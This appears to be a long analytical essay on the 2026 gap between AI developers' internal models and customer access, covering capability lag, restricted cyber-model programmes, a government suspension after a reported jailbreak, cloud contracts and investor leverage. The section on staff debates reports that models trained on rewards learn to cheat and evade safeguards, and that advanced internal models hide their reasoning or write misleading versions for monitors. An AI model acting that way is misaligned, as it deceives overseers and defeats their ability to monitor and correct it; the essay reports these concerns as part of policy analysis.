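The column for 29 points a year estimates how long customers wait at the current pace. The column for 15 points a year shows how long the same improvement would have taken at Anthropic's earlier pace. Before October 2025, Anthropic needed four months to make the progress it now makes during a two-month wait.

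Given METR's confidence interval for the pace, the two-month figure could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.7 months. Epoch AI's data give a similar estimate. Open-weight models' eight-point lag corresponded to four months, so five points would correspond to two and a half months.

The December figure warrants more caution, because it is a single day's comparison and the post may not have described a model that most employees could use. If Anthropic releases an equally good model in the next few weeks, the gap will shrink again.

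The dates of individual models give one delay longer than the estimated two months and one shorter. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the public first got a model of the same class, Fable 5, 15 weeks later, on 9 June. Model 4 scored 178.6, and most employees could use it by late September. Fable 5.2 scored slightly higher and went on general release on 9 November, so the public waited about six weeks for that level of ability.

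The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, in August and had no plans to sell it. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it performed better than Mythos 5. Anthropic may never sell Model 2, but customers could still get an equally capable model, so it helps to track capabilities and not only model names.

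### What the index leaves out

Two models with the same score can be unequally useful to outsiders. When Fable 5 returned in July, a new safety filter sent security-related requests to another model. Saxton describes a debugging test on which Fable's score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Only three of the twelve tasks had reached Fable, and the test counted the rest as failures. The model was as capable as before, but programmers whose work triggered the filter could use it much less, so for them the gap was wider than the index would suggest.

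Developers can also run their models on a much larger scale. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that the companies have roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. The figure is loose, but few customers could run 30,000 research agents. Even if Anthropic released its models without delay, it would get more out of Claude than its customers do.

However, a higher score may make less difference to ordinary work than it seems to. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. A bank that waits three months for a model scoring seven points higher may hardly notice the difference. The same seven points could matter far more to a developer whose researchers hand experiments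 to agents all day, because slightly more reliable agents can work longer without help.

### Results from models nobody could buy

Developers sometimes show what an unreleased model can do by publishing its results. OpenAI did so with its gold-medal mathematics result in 2025 and its disproof of Erdős's conjecture in 2026. In November 2026, an unreleased model produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about how prime numbers are distributed.

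Too little time has passed since November to say how far that model was ahead of release. By 5 December, the proof could show a delay of at most five weeks. The timeline for Mythos Preview is complete. Anthropic published its test results on 7 April, six weeks after staff started using the model, and a model of its class went on general release nine weeks later. Customers therefore knew roughly what to expect for most of the wait.

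Announcements like these set a minimum for what internal models can do. A proof that experts or a computer can check is better evidence than a company's description of its own model. But the developer decides which results to publish and when, and it has a strong incentive to publicize successes in mathematics. A proof is also little evidence of how well the same model can run experiments or get around a security restriction, and it doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much compute the successful one needed.

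### Competition and the length of the delay

The delays of 2026 are short by historical standards. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* reports that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months. The article argues that developers now release models fairly soon after training and testing them, largely because of competition, so employees don't learn about new capabilities much earlier than outsiders do. Its guess is that all the private information inside an AI company is about as useful to a safety researcher as seeing the public information from two and a half months in the future.

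Events in the autumn support the point about competition. In September, Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum from GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive had just called on the industry to slow the release of new capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released more than a dozen models in a single month around October, as Palazzolo notes in *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better*.

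The 2026 evidence doesn't overturn the view that competition keeps delays short, at least at Anthropic, the only developer with a measured gap. But it makes that view less reassuring. Now that the pace of progress has doubled, a developer has to halve its delay to keep the gap the same, and competition cannot remove the time needed to test a model properly.

According to Redwood Research's article, a company whose models speed up its research enough to put it clearly ahead will be under less pressure to release anything, and its delays may lengthen just as each month comes to matter more. Anthropic was not in that position in September, when it was worrying about Astra. But for a company that was, the gap could become very large without unusual secrecy. If Anthropic waited seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, its staff would be using models about 17 points ahead of its customers' at the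 current pace, more than three times Brinton's average.

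## When access is granted to selected customers

Some customers get a new model sooner than others. Under restricted release, the stage between internal-only use and general release, only outsiders chosen by the developer or a government can test the model and complain about it.

A developer can also sell a model to everyone and restrict only the version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2.

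### How a customer gets in

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the company's admissions process for security work, which since 6 October 2026 has had three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
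| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals must show a government identity document, and organisations must show their business registration. For the Red Team tier, a firm that tests other companies' security must also show evidence of its standing, such as an accreditation or credit for finding a recent flaw. A small firm without such evidence can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year and has two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of recent work. Anthropic makes the decisions, but it reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government.

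Successful applicants must meet security requirements and, by default, let Anthropic keep their data to look for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the usual retention period as 30 days. These applicants may use the model only on their own systems unless Anthropic separately approves each service or product they want to offer. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let a firm's customers send their own prompts to the model. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion".

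Google runs a similar scheme. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company checks applicants' security history and ethical record. Partners may give access only to their own security teams, must track how employees use it, and may not share or resell access.

Unlike in an ordinary sale, a customer that wants access has to persuade the developer to grant it and accepts more supervision than other buyers do.

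### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview was the first of the year's major restricted releases. Anthropic expected other developers to build models with similar hacking abilities soon, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

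Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, an average of about $2 million per organisation. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June, the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also admitted NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

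The public first got access to a model of this class nine weeks after the April announcement, when Fable 5 went on sale with its safeguards. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, has never gone on general release. In August, Anthropic made it available in another form by putting it into Claude Security, its product for finding flaws in software. Anthropic also planned to put the model into partners' security tools, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

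### The June restrictions

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company turned both models off for every customer, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

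The government cited national security. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amazon had found the problem and alerted the administration. A US official told Axios that the government then ran its own tests.

Anthropic objected that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond what other public models pose, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

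Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency told it to make further fixes. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after almost three weeks without it. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because officials found it easier to trust a short list of known organisations than the public.

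Also on 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government had asked for a limited start while it assessed the model's risks, and that it approved access customer by customer. OpenAI thought Sol was below its own threshold for dangerous cyber abilities, but accepted that there might be risks it had not foreseen. It agreed to the request but argued publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 9 July, 13 days later, OpenAI began releasing Sol to the public after the administration approved it, Quartz (2026) reported.

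### Gemini 4 Argon

By September, developers were including restrictions in their launch plans. OpenAI announced that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit access to its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Google went further with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, by initially giving the public no access. Google said it did this because hackers might misuse the model, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. It also voluntarily gave the US government early access. The first users were cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program, which is meant for organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon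 With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that they got a version without the usual guardrails.

Paying API customers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan were to get access next, but Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that Google had given no date for a general launch. Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The restriction had lasted 13 days, as had the one on GPT-5.6.

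### A head start for defenders, and two classes of customer

The safety argument for restricted release is that defenders can fix flaws before attackers get the model. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD. The maintainers fixed the flaw before Anthropic announced the project.

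In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. It also said that checking and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. A restriction therefore helps only as much as defenders repair while it lasts. Nine weeks was long enough for a good deal of work. Argon's 13 days were probably too few for hospitals or power companies to repair much, though Google still reserves special cyber models for Fairwind partners.

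Critics object that selection creates two classes of customer. Security firms used to compete mainly on staff, data and infrastructure, but now they also need access to the right model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Admission can also help a firm's reputation. In August, Lagonsin's *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (2026) covered ArmorCode's acceptance into Anthropic's program, giving the firm publicity to show its clients that competitors still waiting for approval did not have.

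Anthropic also competes with some of the firms it selects. Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.2, while a security company must ask Anthropic for permission to sell a product built on Mythos.

Excluded organisations may also be less safe. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, the roughly 200 participants in June were one in a thousand. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because many participants maintain software that everyone else uses. A hospital, for example, benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows. The October tiers also let far more people apply. The two-class objection now seems stronger for companies that want to build products than for those that only want to defend themselves.

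### What selection does to bargaining

A customer that fears being excluded can less credibly threaten to leave. Suppose a security firm pays a developer $2 million a month and wants it to stop storing the firm's data. Agreeing would cost the developer $150,000 a month in extra monitoring. If the model is on general release and a rival sells something nearly as good, the developer might estimate a one in ten chance that the firm would leave if refused. Refusing would then cost the developer an expected $200,000 a month, so it agrees.

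Under restricted release, the firm's competitors also have the model and would win its clients if it gave up access, so the chance that it leaves might fall to one in fifty. If an applicant waiting for access would take over most of the firm's capacity and pay $1.5 million a month for it, the developer would lose only $500,000 when the firm left. The developer's expected loss from refusing the firm's request is now $10,000, so it refuses.

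An excluded firm pays nothing for the restricted model, so it can only threaten to withdraw its spending on the developer's other models. A bank that spends $10 million a month on Fable might get into a program that way, but a start-up that spends $500 could not. If developers respond to such threats, the firms that remain excluded will mostly be those with the least leverage.

The evidence from 2026 is mostly consistent with this. Axios found that organisations spent the two months after the Glasswing announcement lobbying Anthropic to include them. By late autumn, so many had applied for Red Team Access that reviews were taking longer than the two-week target.

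Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, so the same imbalance does not appear in prices. In return for being selected, customers accept supervision and limits on what they can sell.

But a small group of important customers might bargain harder. In a preview with 20 customers of equal size, each accounts for 5% of usage, and they could agree on a joint demand far more easily than Anthropic's 11,900 large customers could. The developer may also need them for reasons other than money. Glasswing's first partners were using free credits, so Anthropic would have freed up computing capacity if one had left. But if JPMorganChase or Microsoft had publicly left because it thought the model was unsafe, Anthropic would have found it much harder to justify a general release.

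Amazon showed how powerful a single partner can be in June, when it reported a problem to the government and Anthropic lost its best products within days of launching them. Few other customers could do this, because Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing capacity, and its warning reached the Treasury Secretary. Amazon also did not need special access to test Fable 5, which was on general release at the time.

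Anthropic's data rules suggest that selected customers can benefit from the leverage of ordinary ones. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for both Fable and Mythos, and admitted in June that the policy had "real costs" with customers. It has since been developing a system that lets eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Until that is ready, some approved customers that already had an exemption can keep that exemption for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has not said who persuaded it, but Fable had far more buyers, and they could more easily move to a rival. Anthropic would have had less reason to compromise if Mythos had been its only product.

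### When the government chooses

The developers of Mythos Preview and Argon chose to restrict access to those models. In June, the US government decided who got access, and developers could not grant it without official approval. Customers could therefore achieve little by complaining to Anthropic or OpenAI and had to make their case to the government.

Switching was also harder from 26 to 30 June, when the public could buy neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Axios that AI had progressed rapidly because developers kept overtaking one another. Customers' leverage also depends on this competition, because a buyer can't threaten to move to a rival's new model if the government is holding that one back as well.

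The government gained much of the power that customers lost. Its agencies got Anthropic to change its safeguards in under three weeks, although they were not major customers for either model. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models. No customer in any of the year's disputes had been able to restrict what the company's own staff did.

This power only partly substitutes for customers' leverage. The officials were worried about foreigners and hackers, and would not have helped a bank with complaints about reliability or price. An executive order Trump signed earlier in June set up a voluntary process for vetting models for up to 30 days before public release. If a developer never planned to release a model, that process would have no launch to delay.

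Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest models, without any law or oversight. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access could undermine the country's strategy for winning the AI race. The article also mentions two evaluations in which Chinese models had already caught up with the best American ones in cybersecurity. If so, the restrictions denied American customers capabilities that attackers could get elsewhere. But Epoch AI later estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which suggests that defenders could still get a useful head start.

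Others wanted the government involved but under clearer rules. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, called the government's role "super important" and said it needed to balance safety with broad access. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts, but it argued that the June order did not meet that standard.

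### The staff debate over keeping models internal

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. In November, they and other researchers were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, which would exclude even selected customers. Some thought the companies should stop training new frontier models entirely.

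Part of their concern was about training models by trial and error, with rewards for passing tests. As models become more capable, they get better at earning these rewards by cheating, which can include getting around safeguards. Researchers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. According to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

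Project Glasswing was designed to keep a dangerous tool away from people who would misuse it. Choosing customers carefully does little about a model that deceives its own developer, because such a model could also deceive a well-run bank. This may be why the debate had moved beyond restricted release to internal-only use and to stopping training.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security, and said it might hold back again even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. Neither company told Axios that it would stop releasing frontier models. Some employees still feared that executives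 would put profits first.

The anonymous sources described the unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones, though alarmed people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. At Anthropic, the measured gap in early December was only about three months of progress. Either the models that worried the sources had not been scored publicly, or the sources were reacting to behaviour that a capability index does not measure, such as hidden reasoning.

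Some of the people Mills spoke to favoured a compromise in which the most capable models stay inside the companies and outsiders buy narrower products based on them. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) describes these as products for work, science and other fields that would not give customers the models' full power. Under Anthropic's security program, an approved firm can already do something similar by using Claude for its clients and giving them only finished work that its staff have reviewed. If Anthropic sold its best model's work this way, a drug company could buy a list of promising molecules without sending the model a prompt. The company could check the molecules in a laboratory and stop paying if they were bad, but it could not test the model for the behaviour that worried Anthropic's employees.

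## What cloud partners and investors can still demand

A developer that keeps its best model for internal use still depends on cloud partners for the machines to run it, and may depend on investors for the money to pay for them. Both could put pressure on the developer over a model that no customer can buy, but they may not want to.

### Reselling models and renting out machines

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic and resell its models. They also own shares in the company and buy its models for their own use (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

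Cloud marketplaces, which resell Anthropic's models, provided 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). A reseller can threaten to drop Anthropic's models or promote a rival's. Anthropic would probably lose less than that reseller's share of sales, because some customers would buy directly or through another cloud. If Anthropic withheld its best model, the reseller would have only older models to drop.

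A cloud supplier has a more powerful threat, because withdrawing its machines would leave the developer with less capacity for every model, including those used only internally. But the supplier is paid whether the machines serve customers or run experiments, so it may not mind if the developer withholds a model.

Suppose a cloud partner makes $20 million a month in profit from reselling a developer's models and $100 million from renting machines to the developer. The developer then withholds its best model, and the resale profit falls to $8 million. If the developer moves the idle machines to research, the partner's total profit falls by $12 million, or 10%. If the developer also rents 15% more machines because its research has become so productive, the partner makes another $15 million from rentals, and its total profit is $3 million higher than before the model was withheld.

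Some suppliers also compete with the developer. Google and SpaceX rent machines to Anthropic and train their own frontier models, so they could lose a great deal if an internal model helped Anthropic pull far ahead. This gives them a reason to stop renting to Anthropic that a non-competing supplier wouldn't have, and they could use the machines themselves.

### Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers

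In its amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes these minimums however little it uses, but pays only as the suppliers deliver capacity. The Google and Microsoft agreements run until 2033, and the Amazon agreement runs until 2036. Anthropic can end them only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, though it can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement if Microsoft never delivers the capacity.

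These terms make it hard for Anthropic to leave and expensive for a supplier to stop serving it. The minimum Anthropic must pay Google averages roughly $17 billion a year. If Google cut off Anthropic's access to its machines because it disliked how Anthropic was using an internal model, Google would lose that income and might well be the party in breach of contract.

What cloud partners and investors can demand depends on their contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed in October. They include heavily redacted financing agreements with Amazon and Google, but not the main cloud-service contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether those suppliers have any say over how Anthropic uses their machines.

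SpaceX can leave much more easily. Its AI subsidiary, SpaceXAI, agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity into 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all of the capacity arrives in December 2026, compared with the roughly $3.3 billion a month it spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

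Anthropic would struggle to replace that much capacity in 90 days. In the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). From early 2027, SpaceX could therefore make a serious threat to withdraw the capacity. It would have to give up $3.1 billion a month to do so, unless it found another tenant or wanted the machines for its own Grok models. There is no public sign that SpaceX has used this leverage to ask Anthropic for anything.

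Having several suppliers limits the damage any one of them can do. In the earlier 100-unit example, a developer that lost a quarter of its compute would lose only 13% of its total value, because it would drop its least useful work first. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and data-centre hosts. One is an $11.6 billion commitment to Akamai, which Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name.

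Rijo puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. OpenAI has also spread its orders across suppliers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of OpenAI contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. OpenAI has not disclosed cancellation terms for most of that sum, so outsiders can't tell how firmly its suppliers are committed to it.

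### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is unusual because its published terms mention models that OpenAI never intends to sell. Microsoft (2025) announced these terms on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and Microsoft held about 27% of the new company.

The agreement gives Microsoft intellectual property rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its rights to research, meaning OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models and systems, last until 2030 or until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. The research category includes "models intended for internal deployment or research only". It excludes model architecture, weights (a model's learned parameters), and the code for running and fine-tuning models, which Microsoft keeps rights to for longer.

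Under these terms, Microsoft would, at least at first, have rights even in a model that OpenAI kept in-house, so OpenAI would gain less by hiding the work. But those rights would not let Microsoft veto how OpenAI uses the model, including for its own research. The announcement also doesn't explain what access Microsoft would get in practice.

The time limit also gives OpenAI an incentive to keep a model internal, because from 2031 Microsoft would still have rights to a model OpenAI sold, but perhaps not to one it used only internally. If the panel verified AGI in 2028, the research rights would end then, just when an internal model might be most powerful. The boundary between the research rights and the longer-lasting rights is unclear, because the longer-lasting rights cover weights and architecture, which every internal model also has.

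The panel was a concession to Microsoft. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration, which OpenAI could have used to end or change Microsoft's rights. After that date, OpenAI had to convince the panel's independent experts that it had reached AGI.

In the same deal, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to be OpenAI's compute provider, though OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. On 27 February 2026, the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed.

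Microsoft and OpenAI then amended their agreement on 27 April. Microsoft lost its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from reselling them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to others. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

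Reaching AGI no longer ends the payments, but the announced terms that Willison quotes do not mention research rights. It is therefore unclear whether Microsoft still has the October 2025 rights to internal-only models, or whether the panel still affects those rights.

OpenAI's products also still launch first on Microsoft's cloud unless Microsoft can't or won't support them, according to w.media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms* (2026). That term would not apply to a model OpenAI never launches.

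OpenAI had already found another large partner in Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in the company. OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft hinted at disputing the deal but took no legal action. OpenAI was becoming less dependent on Microsoft, and Microsoft accepted weaker terms a few months later.

### Conditions on Google's and Amazon's money

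Google and Amazon have not announced any comparable right to Anthropic's internal models. Their published conditions concern financing.

In March 2026, Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of non-voting shares in Anthropic and to provide up to $20 billion more on request through December 2030. The additional funding depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months. If Anthropic misses a target, Google can defer the funding tied to it. Zinner says Anthropic has historically exceeded the targets, which are redacted in the filing.

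A revenue target discourages a developer from withholding its best model, even if the target doesn't mention withholding. If Anthropic kept its best model to itself and customers left for a rival's, it could lose funding from Google as well as revenue from those customers. But Google could not use the target to object if Anthropic still met it by selling an older model.

Amazon bought about $5 billion of the same shares and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. As far as the public terms show, a data centre used only for internal experiments would count as much as one serving customers. Unlike Google's condition, which favours selling, Amazon's therefore favours building capacity.

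Broadcom, which leases AI chips to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, in place of rent. The notes pay 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a breach period. Broadcom wants Anthropic to stay solvent, but it has no obvious reason to care which models Anthropic sells.

| Term | Effect if a developer never sells its best model |
|---|---|
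| Microsoft's 2025 research rights at OpenAI | Cover internal-only models until 2030 or verified AGI, if the April 2026 amendment left them in place |
| OpenAI's launches on Microsoft's cloud first | None, because there is no launch |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Microsoft may receive less if OpenAI's sales fall and the payments have not reached the cap |
| Google's revenue targets for Anthropic | Google can defer funding if total revenue falls short |
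| Amazon's capacity milestones for Anthropic | None, if Anthropic keeps adding machines |
| Anthropic's minimum payments to three clouds | Anthropic still owes them and has less revenue to pay them with |
| SpaceX's 90-day exit | SpaceX can take away machines whatever Anthropic runs on them |

Only Microsoft's research rights deal specifically with internal models. The other terms affect those models through funding or computing hardware, and none explicitly gives a partner the right to inspect a model or set safeguards for it.

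### Developers that own their machines

No outside cloud partner has this kind of leverage over Google DeepMind. Its parent company owns data centres, designs AI chips and sells the models through its own cloud business. Google also earns money from advertising and other products, so it doesn't need to sell Gemini to pay for the next version. If Google decided to keep a model in-house, its cloud managers might complain about lost sales, but they report to the same executives as the researchers.

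Google still needs electricity and outside manufacturers for its chips. Those suppliers could slow its expansion, but the machines it already owns would keep running after a dispute, whereas a company that rents machines, such as Anthropic, can lose ones it is using today.

Long-term data centre leases are a step towards independence from cloud partners. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists a twenty-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus among Anthropic's commitments. A landlord that supplies space and power doesn't resell Claude, so it loses nothing directly if Anthropic stops selling a model. But a developer that leases or builds its own data centres depends more on investors, because it has to find the money years before the data centres bring in any revenue.

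### Investors in place of customers

Anthropic (2026) announced the closing of its initial public offering on 20 November. Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The company received about $91.6 billion from the offering and another $26.0 billion from a private sale of non-voting shares, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). The combined amount is about seven times the $17.0 billion it earned from customers in the third quarter.

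The offering eases the shortage of cash that would otherwise force a research-minded developer to sell its best model. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the offering, by Mowshowitz's count, so it now has very roughly $249 billion. In the third quarter it had an adjusted profit of $1.8 billion, but an operating loss of $567 million once the costs excluded from that figure were included. Its operating costs for the quarter were about $17.5 billion, including a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme.

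If Anthropic lost every customer and spent $15.5 billion a quarter, its money would last four years. If its costs doubled every year, the money would last a little over two years. That may be enough for a company that expects AI to transform its research within two years. A developer that withheld only its best model would keep some revenue and could continue longer.

Money from the offering can't replace customer revenue indefinitely. Anthropic's commitments are more than three times its cash, and investors bought the shares partly because customers were paying. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) cites a warning in the filing that failing to meet some obligations could trigger defaults on others, speed up debt repayments and put access to computing infrastructure at risk. If revenue collapsed, lenders and suppliers could quickly gain leverage over the company.

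### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic told prospective investors about the dangers of using its own models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the models write much of the company's code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". If the models behaved badly, they could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic also warned that it might become less able to measure how well its models are aligned.

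The amendment of 2 November added that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Eight days later, the company reported that it had met the threshold. Investors bought their shares knowing this, so they will struggle to argue later that the company hid its reliance on internal models.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as a promise to accept embedded evaluators, but he thinks Anthropic would slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry did too. He also thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic has withheld models before, as with Mythos Preview, but investors would be unwise to treat the filing as a commitment either to release or to withhold its best model.

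### What shareholders can demand

Public shareholders can ask questions, vote, sue, or sell their shares. Voting gives them little power at Anthropic, because the founders' special share outvotes all other shareholders combined on most matters. However, according to Anthropic's filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors.

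The trust's power also has limits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a safeguard for stockholders that requires a supermajority, and the required supermajority grows over time. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but sees it more as a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

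Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives them a defence if shareholders complain that withholding a dangerous model costs money. The purpose is so broad that they could equally use it to defend selling a useful model or keeping one in-house to do safety research.

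Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this status. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School on for-profit companies with a guardian of their mission that can override investors. Only three companies, including Anthropic, have ever had one, so there is little experience of how such arrangements work under pressure. Of the other two arrangements, one failed spectacularly and the other has already had a crisis.

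Shareholders who can't win a vote can still sell their shares. Selling doesn't take cash out of Anthropic, but it lowers the price at which the company can issue new shares. To raise $50 billion, Anthropic would have to issue about 602 million shares at $83 each, or about 833 million at $60. The lower price would dilute existing owners, including the founders and staff, more. The threat of selling matters most to a developer that needs another large sum soon, and after November Anthropic may be able to wait.

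### Whether shareholders want the best model sold

Investors who care about the next few quarters have good reason to oppose internal-only use, because it would reduce sales without reducing costs. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that the offering would force Anthropic to choose between innovation and results for public investors, and that in the near term the company would put Claude Code's cost efficiency ahead of more capability. That would put pressure on Anthropic to earn money from existing products, but not necessarily to release its best model.

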